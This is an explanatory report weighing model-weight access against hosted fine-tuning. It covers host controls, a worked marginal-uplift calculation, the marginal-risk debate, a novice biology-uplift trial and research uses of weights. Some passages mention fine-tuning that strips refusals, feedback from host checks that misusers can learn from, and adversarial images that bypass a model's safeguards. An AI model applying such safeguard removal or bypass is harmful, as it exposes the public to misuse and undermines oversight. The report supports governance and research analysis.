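# Model weights or fine-tuning access: which gives more help to malicious and to well-meaning users

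## What do weight access and fine-tuning access each allow?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns the text it receives into new text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A developer sets them through training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text from a vast body of writing, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it. The trained weights are a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

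Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. It starts from weights that already capture grammar, facts and some reasoning, so it takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training. Companies use it to give a model a house style or a specialist vocabulary. The same procedure can make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

Most users have only prompting access. They send inputs and read outputs through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another running on someone else's machines). Some companies also offer fine-tuning access, which lets a customer train the model further on the company's machines and use the result through the API without receiving the weights. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which gives the public weight access. A model released this way is an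 open-weight model, and one whose weights the developer keeps is a closed model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a developer can shut down a fine-tuning API, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded and passed on.

### One hospital, two arrangements

A hospital might want a model to draft discharge letters the way its doctors write them. It might have thousands of old records, each with the notes on a patient's stay and the doctor's letter.

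With fine-tuning access, the hospital mostly just prepares and uploads examples, and OpenAI does the training. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the steps. The hospital puts its examples in a file, each pairing an input with the answer it wants. It needs at least ten, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good ones. The hospital uploads the file and picks a base model, and OpenAI's machines adjust the weights until the outputs resemble the examples, which may take minutes or hours. The hospital then gets a name for the new model, starting with something like "ft:gpt-4.1-nano", to use in its API requests. It can see the model's answers and a few figures on how the training went, but not the weights.

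The host, meanwhile, receives the hospital's records, first the training examples and then the notes of every new patient whose letter the model drafts. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), tells customers in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that their data never leaves its secure environment, but AWS controls that environment, so the hospital has to trust AWS. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treat training material as the customer's own content. They also allow Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep and review inputs and outputs for any model it designates a "Covered Model", even where it had agreed to keep nothing.

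With weight access, the hospital can download the model and keep its records in the building. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits of local hosting as privacy for sensitive data, a model version that doesn't change unless the user changes it, and unrestricted fine-tuning. According to the paper, just loading Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision. Those chips cost about $200,000, before the cost of servers. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which works out to about 41 H100s, or about $1 million.

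Few hospitals would buy that. They could use a cheaper method such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small part of the model, or a smaller model, which might run on a personal computer. They could also rent machines by the hour. The records would then sit on a cloud company's computers, but the hospital would still decide what software runs there and could move its files elsewhere.

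The two arrangements differ most in who can stop the project. OpenAI can refuse the hospital's training file, withhold the tuned model, close the account or retire the base model. Nobody can do any of this to a hospital that has the weights on its own disks, and the developer may not even know that the hospital exists. A fraud gang would also want privacy from the host, a model version that doesn't change and the freedom to train on anything. Solaiman and colleagues list unmonitored use by criminals among the risks of local hosting.

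### Five kinds of access

The hospital only wants letters, but other users, especially researchers, want to do things to a model that writing letters doesn't require. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked how much access outsiders need for safety research on closed models, and sorted the possible access into five kinds.

Sampling means giving the model prompts and collecting its outputs. It can also include seeing the probability the model gave each candidate for the next piece of text, and choosing the rule that picks among them. Fine-tuning ranges from training on examples to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a grader scores them. It also includes training with a custom loss function, in which the user decides what counts as an error. Inspecting means looking at the weights, the activations (the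 intermediate values the model computes for a given input) and the gradients (how the error would change if each weight changed slightly). Modifying means changing those internal values while the model runs, for instance setting one part to zero to see what the model can no longer do. Background information, which Bucknall and Trager call "meta", covers the training data, copies of the model from partway through training, sibling models of other sizes, and facts about the design.

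| Kind of access | With the weights | With hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | All of it, by any rule the user cares to program | Prompts and outputs, plus whatever probabilities and settings the host exposes |
| Fine-tuning | Any method, data and loss function | The host's methods, on data the host accepts |
| Inspecting | Everything | A few training figures |
| Modifying | Everything | Nothing directly; training changes weights the user cannot see |
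| Background information | Design and size; the rest only if the developer publishes it | Only what the developer publishes |

Anyone with a model's weights can sample from the model, fine-tune it, inspect it and modify it, because all four are operations on the same files by the same machine. The computer has to calculate every activation to produce a single word, so saving or overwriting those values takes a little extra code. A developer who publishes weights therefore cannot allow sampling while preventing modification. A licence can forbid some uses, but users will still be able to carry them out.

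Fine-tuning access includes only the features the host chooses to build. OpenAI's guide offers a choice of training methods and a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data, but no way to supply a custom loss function. AWS lets customers write the code that grades answers in reinforcement fine-tuning, so a host can give customers control over one part of training and not another. A host could in principle also offer inspection and modification remotely, but ordinary fine-tuning services don't.

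Kembery and colleagues regard the scheme of access types as provisional and note that a user with access to one part of a model may be able to extract information about another. Model weights come without the training data, so a researcher who finds an odd behaviour in an open-weight model may still be unable to tell where it came from.

### The host's points of control

A host can intervene at five points, the first of which is before training, when it can screen the file of examples. OpenAI has refused customers' fine-tuning jobs over an "unsafe training file", in at least one case after the data had passed the company's public moderation filter.

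The host can test a fine-tuned model after training. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks each tuned model against a list of categories that includes violence, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass mark, and if too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Honest customers who failed by accident need that feedback to repair their data, but malicious customers can also learn from it.

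The host's next opportunity to catch misuse comes when people use the tuned model. This is probably the broadest opportunity, because every request passes through the host's machines. The host can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs and look for patterns across weeks. Anthropic, for example, has the right to review the use of its Covered Models. Someone who runs downloaded weights has no filter unless they install one.

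The host can also close a customer's account or block access to part of the service. Anthropic, for example, runs programmes that give approved customers access to particular models or capabilities, and it reserves the right to suspend or end that access.

Finally, the host can withdraw the model from everybody, the one control that affects honest and dishonest customers alike. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but allows faster retirement where safety requires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail. In April 2026, a customer running a live service on tuned copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro asked in a company forum post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, whether those copies would stop working when Google shut down the base model on 17 October, and whether any newer model would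 accept tuning. A hospital with its own copy of the weights can keep running the model after the host withdraws it.

The role of host may also be split between two companies. When AWS serves a Claude model, Anthropic's terms state that Anthropic cannot see the customer's inputs and outputs, except for Covered Models, so the developer who knows the model best may see the least of its use. AWS also sets its own retirement dates.

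### Hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models

Many hosts offer fine-tuning of models that anyone can download. In March 2026, Amazon added a dozen more of these models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to one of its fine-tuning services (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Google Cloud offers fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). Microsoft's Foundry platform offers it for a smaller gpt-oss model, Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 32B, and Mistral's Ministral 3B.

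For the hospital, this is much like fine-tuning a closed model. It uploads a file, and the host does the training and manages the hardware. But a customer whom AWS turns away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. The host's controls therefore no longer protect the model itself, and they restrict only customers who lack the hardware or skill to leave. That group may be large, and it includes many hospitals and some of the less able criminals.

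Withdrawing a hosted model likewise has much less effect when its weights have been released. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* records that AWS removed Meta's Llama 3.2 models from Bedrock, its main service for hosted models, on 7 July 2026. Requests to them through Bedrock now fail, but anyone who had downloaded the weights still has them. The difference between weight access and fine-tuning access is therefore greatest for models whose developers have not released the weights.

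### What is on offer in late 2026

Companies with closed models have been offering less fine-tuning access. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled a table that serves as a baseline. Anthropic's leading model was then Claude Sonnet 4.5, but customers could tune only the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, and customers could tune three versions of GPT-4.1 and a small reasoning model called o4-mini. Of the three companies, only Google let customers tune its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

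OpenAI has since begun to shut down the service. It launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, letting customers tune the model without negotiating a contract, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models through the service. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On 2 July, it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 23 October 2026 for o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1. According to Tessl, a software vendor, OpenAI told developers that its newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning. Some customers on OpenAI's forum suspected that the company wanted to save money or computing power.

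Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, kept offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after OpenAI stopped, but only to customers who had signed up by 31 March 2026. It plans to retire deployed copies of GPT-4o a year after that date.

Customers can probably no longer fine-tune any Claude model. In November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models, and Haiku as Anthropic's most compact model. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Haiku as tunable in one data-centre region. But AWS had moved Haiku to "Legacy" status in that region on 10 March, and its rules bar new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. It switched the model off there on 10 September. Under its terms, Anthropic still "may offer"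 fine-tuning, so private arrangements or a later return remain possible.

The same rule has shortened the rest of Amazon's list. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 became Legacy on 30 September 2026, so customers can't start new jobs on them in Bedrock. The remaining language models are mainly Amazon's own Nova family, along with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B for reinforcement fine-tuning.

Google's position is less clear. In April 2026 a customer complained in the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that none of the newer generation could be tuned. In June, *Allowlist request* reported that the menu still showed only the 2.5 models and asked for access to a restricted preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. That same month, *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), from the news site StreamingMeme, summarised Google's documentation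 as covering Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series (the only Pro model listed was 2.5 Pro). If that second-hand summary is right and Google shuts down 2.5 Pro in October as planned, the only Gemini models left for tuning will be from the lighter Flash line.

So outsiders who compare the two kinds of access are usually comparing different models. In the Institute's table, Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai had released the weights of their frontier models, while OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba had released the weights of only weaker models. In November 2025, a hospital could download Z.ai's best model and retrain it at will, but it could not fine-tune GPT-5 on OpenAI's public service.

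## How can the difference in uplift be calculated?

A hospital that can already download Z.ai's best model gains little when another company publishes weights of about the same quality. The same goes for a fraud gang. What any form of access adds depends on what people could have done without it, and that difference is their marginal uplift. For a group of people, it is:

*marginal uplift = number of people able to use the access × (what each can do with it − what each could do with the best alternative)*

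Net marginal uplift is the total for well-meaning people minus the total for malicious ones. A developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering fine-tuning on its own machines would work out the net figure for each and compare them:

*difference = net marginal uplift of weight access − net marginal uplift of fine-tuning access*

A positive difference favours publishing the weights.

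Far fewer people can be able to use a form of access than are allowed to. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, but few have the hardware and skill to run it. Solaiman and colleagues note that a simple interface brings in people with no technical training, including malicious ones, and that wider reach tends to increase both the number of people who benefit and the number who might do harm. A user's best alternative to a given form of access could be another open-weight model, prompting access to a closed one, a search engine or a textbook.

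### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Harm and benefit are both measured in points, and one point of harm cancels one point of benefit.

Twenty would-be misusers can each do 2 points of harm with the tools they already have. With the weights of a new model, each can do 5, so weight access adds 20 × 3 = 60 points of harm. If the developer offers only fine-tuning access, its checks stop or deter most of them. Four can still do 5 points of harm each, so fine-tuning access adds 4 × 3 = 12 points.

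Weight access also gives 500 researchers 0.3 points each, or 150 in total. Fine-tuning access helps only 400 researchers, because some can't use the service, and gives them 0.2 points each, or 80 in total, because some of their work needs the weights. The net figure is 90 for weights and 68 for fine-tuning, a difference of 22 in favor of weights.

Now suppose a rival has already published a model that lets each misuser do 4.5 points of harm. The new model adds only half a point per misuser. Researchers have also moved much of their work to the rival's model, so either form of access to the new one gives each researcher just 0.1. The lead of weights over fine-tuning access falls to 2.

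Finally, suppose there is no such rival and the new model is much more dangerous, raising misusers from 2 to 10. With the researchers' original figures, weights come out 58 behind fine-tuning access.

| Invented case | Weight access | Fine-tuning access | Lead of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 150 − 60 = 90 | 80 − 12 = 68 | 22 |
| Rival open-weight model already out | 50 − 10 = 40 | 40 − 2 = 38 | 2 |
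| More dangerous model | 150 − 160 = −10 | 80 − 32 = 48 | −58 |

With the researchers' original figures, publishing the weights produces 70 more points of research benefit than fine-tuning access but lets in 16 more misusers. Its net advantage is therefore 70 minus 16 times the harm the model adds per misuser, and it disappears once that harm reaches about 4.4 points. A developer who is confident about the research benefits but doesn't know whether the added harm is 3 points or 8 can't tell which arrangement is better.

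### What the sum leaves out

An average of three points of harm per misuser could come from a steady run of small frauds, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance that each misuser causes a disaster worth 3,000 points. The sum is the same in both cases, but most governments wouldn't treat them alike. A country can absorb small frauds, but it might give up a lot of research to reduce the chance of a disaster from about 2%, with 20 misusers, to about 0.4%, with four.

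The sum also describes a single moment, so it ignores the permanence of published weights.

Measuring benefit and harm in a common unit also involves a hidden moral judgement. Researchers and their readers get the benefits, while the harm falls on people who had no say in the release. There is no agreed way to weigh a useful paper on how models work against the harm to a victim of fraud. If a point of harm counts double, the original lead of 22 becomes a deficit of 26.

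Misusers may also combine several models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone. Suppose that each of two models takes a misuser to 4 points, but the pair takes the same person to 7. Comparing the second model only with the first would suggest that it adds nothing, when it adds 3 points. It is better to compare everything the misuser could use with the new model against everything they could use without it.

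Williams and colleagues also question whether misusers would use the best alternative. Misusers may not know that a more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to switch to, particularly if they have to move from a hosted service to running the weights themselves. A famous model with weak safeguards could then add a lot of harm even though a more dangerous but obscure one is already free to download. The "best alternative" in the formula should therefore be the best one a person would realistically use.

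### The marginal-risk approach

The subtraction in the formula comes from the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing the danger of open-weight models by estimating the risk they add to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already pose.

The method has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, since a lone hacker works differently from a state. The second and third steps are to describe how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models and which defences already limit it. The analyst then presents evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, assesses how easily defenders could respond, perhaps using the same models, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

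Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. One gap was in biosecurity, where a model's ability to give accurate information about dangerous pathogens is weak evidence of marginal risk if the same information is on the internet.

They also tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and the models needed so little computing power that some ran on a phone. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,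 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in real cyberattacks.

The baseline can also be a more restricted release of the same model, which brings the method close to comparing weights with fine-tuning access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted release is safe, because an API's safeguards can fail. In the invented example, if the host stops only 8 of the 20 misusers instead of 16, fine-tuning access adds 36 points of harm instead of 12. Weights then lead by 46 points instead of 22, even though they are no safer.

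Kapoor and colleagues don't offer their method as a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks or to account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

A 2024 report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the idea to benefits as well as risks. Under its definition, an effect is marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must differ in size from the effect of similar models whose weights are not widely available. It must exceed the effect that smaller AI models and other technologies, such as search engines, already have. And it must come from future releases, beyond the effect of weights that are already public. The last condition reduces the lead to 2 in the invented case with a rival model.

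NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open-weight models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another. It also expected good evidence of a danger to come late, possibly only after the release that caused it, because most research uses models that are already out.

Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security both told NTIA that marginal risk mattered. The term doesn't specify a baseline, and much depends on which one is chosen, so it is less surprising that two such different organisations agreed. Many evaluations use no baseline, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most still don't systematically compare models with one.

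### Can small steps add up to a large risk?

If each release is compared with the one before, each increase in danger can look small while the total keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to comparing open-weight releases with earlier ones, which it calls "a slippery slope", because these releases can't be undone.

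This problem comes from resetting the baseline after each release, not from simple addition. Suppose that 16 models come out one after another, and each lets the 20 misusers do half a point more harm than the last. Each release adds 10 points of harm, and together they take every misuser from 2 points to 10. The added harm totals 160 points, the same as for the single dangerous model in the example. A running total would show this, but a reviewer who treats each new level of harm as normal sees only a small increase of 10 points each time and approves every release.

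The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can pass that kind of review by taking smaller steps. It also notes that the number of steps grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

Addition fails when several developers act at once. Suppose two companies each plan to publish a model that takes misusers from 2 points to 5. Each can say its own release adds nothing because the other will publish anyway, yet if neither published, the harm would stay at 2. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who became ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could claim that its negligence made no difference, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

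One remedy is to measure uplift from a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state which one they chose.

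However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed baselines could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, though it acknowledges that moving baselines may lead to "risk creep". Companies have made similar arguments. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. Anthropic reasoned in its May 2025 policy that if another company had already passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic lowering its own would be small. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed a similar adjustment if the company rigorously confirmed the rival's capability, announced the change publicly and stayed more protective than the rival.

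Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Companies already find it hard to measure their own models, and they may not know what safeguards a competitor uses. Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever the competitor does. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second that does the same will expose more people to it.

Another reply is that society can adapt between steps. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. That could work for software flaws if the owners of vulnerable systems install the fixes. It would help the victim of a fake sexual image much less if the image is already circulating.

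The companies' argument is strongest when a single developer is deciding whether to release a model and an equally capable one is already free to download, because holding back would protect few people. It is much weaker as a rule for every developer, because each could point to earlier releases to justify its own. A developer could report both how much its release adds to the danger today and how much the danger has risen since a fixed date.

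Some proposals base precautions on how a model compares with others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones, and recommends much lighter precautions for models well below that level. The precautions for a given model therefore change as closed models improve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would instead make openness depend on demonstrated safety, regardless of precedent. Only vetted researchers could download the weights of models above a certain danger threshold.

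### How far do open-weight models lag?

To apply the formula to a real closed model, a developer needs to know how soon people could download an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag of open-weight models at four months in May 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks in July 2026. Both estimates are much shorter than the top of Epoch's 2024 range, which Özcan and colleagues report as roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

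A short lag limits how long a release makes a difference. If the developer of the leading closed model publishes its weights today, and an equally capable open-weight model would otherwise appear in four months, the release gives everyone a four-month head start. Suppose the original figures in the invented example covered a year, and the rival model would end the new model's uplift. Benefits and harms would both shrink to a third, and the lead of weights over fine-tuning access would fall from 22 to about 7.

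The lag may differ between research and misuse. Suppose it is still four months for research, but misusers would have to wait seven months for an equally good hacking model. Compared with fine-tuning access, publishing the weights would then add about 23 points of research and 28 points of harm, a net loss of about 5 points. Relying on a lag measured on general tests can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about a particular danger.

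In some areas, users already have a comparable alternative. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as gpt-oss-120b on questions about practical biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

A developer who relies on a four-month lag is also assuming that DeepSeek, Z.ai or someone else will release the next model too. If they stopped, the effect of the developer's own release would last much longer than calculated. The lag doesn't measure what people can do with the better model, so finding that out requires experiments with people.

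### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on laboratory skills that could be useful for making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

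The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together served as a proxy for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The people scoring the results didn't know who had used a model.

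The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Both this group and the internet group had received four hours of training in using language models. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

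The models seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group completed the step. In a later statistical analysis that pooled the results, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean the models made success less likely.

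These results are much less impressive than the models' scores on written biology tests, where leading models have outperformed experts. Novices may not notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often made mistakes on the task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people who used the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

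The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the central tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process. The models were the best available in mid-2025, so the results may understate what later models can do.

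In the formula's terms, the trial estimates what a novice can do with a language model minus what the same person could do without one. Its baseline is internet access without AI, so it measures the uplift from having any leading model, which for most people would be larger than the uplift from having one more model. Nobody in the trial fine-tuned a model or ran downloaded weights, but there were no safety classifiers, which made the conditions more like those of someone running weights at home.

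Suppose that 20 novices attempted the three central tasks under these conditions. At the internet group's success rate, about 1.3 of them would finish. Hong and colleagues' estimate for those tasks puts the number at about 1.7 with language models, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 3.1. Because that range extends below 1.3, language models could either raise or lower novices' success rate. Trained biologists would need a separate estimate because they are better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions.

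## Which research and development work needs the weights?

In the invented example, weight access gave each researcher 0.3 points and fine-tuning access only 0.2, because some research needs the weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines which research does, by recording what researchers did with the models in several hundred papers. All three authors work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

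Miller and colleagues picked eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024), and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They took the most cited papers for each family, up to 100, which gave them 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, or 516 without duplicates. Many only mentioned a model, and others only prompted one, which researchers can also do with closed models. The remaining 258 papers (242 without duplicates) described work that required the weights. Miller and colleagues counted a use only when they could point to a passage in the paper that showed it.

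For comparison, Miller's team reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, which were among the best closed models of early 2024. In 129 of these papers, the researchers had prompted one of the models, but none had fine-tuned one. The team then searched for papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a closed model. They found eight, all using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which brought the total of closed-model papers to 137.

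| What researchers did with the weights | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly |
| Examination of the model's internals | 27% | Partly |
| Compression | 27% | No |
| Other modification | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | No |
| Combination with other models | 8% | No |
| Hardware testing | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers fall into several categories. The papers were all selected for needing weights, so the shares show what people do with weights, not how much AI research needs them.

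### Retraining, shrinking and joining models

Continued pretraining resumes a model's original training. Unlike fine-tuning, it uses a huge amount of plain text and changes most or all of the weights. One group built an open-weight medical model by training Llama 2 further on a large collection of medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't take datasets of that size or let customers update the whole model. No exact line separates fine-tuning from continued pretraining, and Miller and colleagues mostly used the term they found in each paper.

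Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Researchers can store each weight less precisely or remove some weights altogether. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A team at Nvidia cut a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion and a Llama 3.1 model from 8 billion to 4 billion, using each larger model to train the smaller one. Another group stored Llama 3's weights at very low precision and found that the model became significantly worse. Both groups had to read the weights and save a changed version of them, and a closed model's API allows neither.

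The simplest way to combine two models is to average their weights. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in another with the same layout, the merged model gets 0.6. One group tried three ways of merging a general-purpose model with one specialised in biology. The merged models, which also had some fine-tuning, did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular medical tests.

Other researchers join models that handle different kinds of data. SkinGPT-4, which assesses photographs of skin diseases, consists of a vision model, an open-weight language model and a layer that connects them (despite the name, the language model isn't GPT-4). The connecting layer converts the vision model's output into numbers that the language model uses internally. An ordinary API accepts text and perhaps images, but not these numbers.

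The "other modification" group is varied. Researchers in Singapore looked for the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that matter most for safety, then edited those layers so that the models resisted attempts to trick them but still did well on harmless prompts. A team at Meta changed how Llama 2 tracks word order so that it could handle longer documents.

FlashAttention is the best-known example in this group, with more than 2,000 citations, but it is a weak example of work that needs the weights. It speeds up the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, and university researchers demonstrated it on GPT-2 in 2022. It changes how the computer does this calculation and doesn't change the weights, so its inventors could have tested much of it on a newly trained model, as long as they had the design and the code.

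Only three papers tested hardware, but they had the clearest need for the weights. One group compressed a version of Llama 3 that could also read images and ran it on a MacBook Pro and a Xiaomi phone. Testing how well a model runs on a device requires having the model on that device. By contrast, a host could in principle do continued pretraining for a customer. When Miller and colleagues classify a use as needing weights, they sometimes mean that the files must be on the user's own machine and sometimes only that no company offered the service.

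### Looking inside a model

A researcher who sees only a model's outputs can notice that its behaviour has changed, but will struggle to find which part of the model is responsible. With the weights, researchers have traced how particular layers build up a prediction, and have tracked weight changes during training to estimate how much each training example influenced the result. One team found that even a small edit to one layer could lead a model to give harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. This finding is useful to anyone who plans to adapt a model and test it properly afterwards.

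The same access can help attackers. Researchers who could see a model's internal values made images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time, and one kind of image bypassed its safeguards. A defender would want to know about this weakness before using the model on pictures from strangers, but the knowledge would also help a criminal.

During a fine-tuning job, OpenAI's service showed customers only the error on their training data, the error on held-out data, and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. These figures show whether the model is learning the examples, but not what has changed inside it.

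### Why most fine-tuning papers could not use OpenAI's service

Miller and colleagues judged that most of the 174 papers that involved fine-tuning could not have been done with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, even though 149 of them trained a model on new data, which sounds like what such a service is for. Some researchers had more data than it accepted, some needed to adjust things it kept fixed, and some used training methods it didn't offer.

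In June 2025, the limit was 512 megabytes of training data, or roughly 85 million words of English, although customers could ask for more. The hospital from the earlier example could upload thousands of discharge letters, with the notes for each, and stay well under the limit. The limit mostly affects researchers who want to teach a model a whole field or language. Some papers didn't state how much data they used, so Miller's team couldn't tell whether the limit would have prevented the research.

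OpenAI also let customers change only a few settings: how many examples the model processed before each adjustment, how large the adjustments were, and how many times training went through the data. One group in the sample wanted to extend a model's Chinese vocabulary, which none of these settings could do. A language model works with a fixed list of text pieces, each with its own row of weights, so adding Chinese characters to the list means adding rows.

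Developing new training methods is perhaps the strongest reason to have the weights. In preference tuning, for instance, a model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton found a simpler formula that doesn't need the copy, and used it to train what they claimed was the strongest model with 8 billion weights at the time. Customers who fine-tune through OpenAI can only choose between its methods, so they can't try out a new formula like this one.

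Stanford researchers had the same freedom in 2021, when they used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way of adapting a model to a task while leaving most of it unchanged. Other researchers have since cited their paper more than 4,000 times. People who never used GPT-2's weights could still use the method, so counting the users of a model's weights can understate the benefit.

The eight papers that did fine-tune a closed model show that the fine-tuning service was enough for some questions. In one, researchers trained GPT-3 through the API, and the first Llama using its weights, on 3,600 invented statements of the form "A is B". Neither model could then infer that B is A, so the API gave the same answer as the weights.

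In two other cases, the service limited what researchers could conclude. Researchers who tuned GPT-3.5 for the American bar exam could change a few settings but found it hard to interpret their effects. Another team trained GPT-3.5 to plan a self-driving car's movements but couldn't measure how long the model itself took to respond, so they couldn't say whether the system was fast enough for a real road.

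### What prompting is enough for

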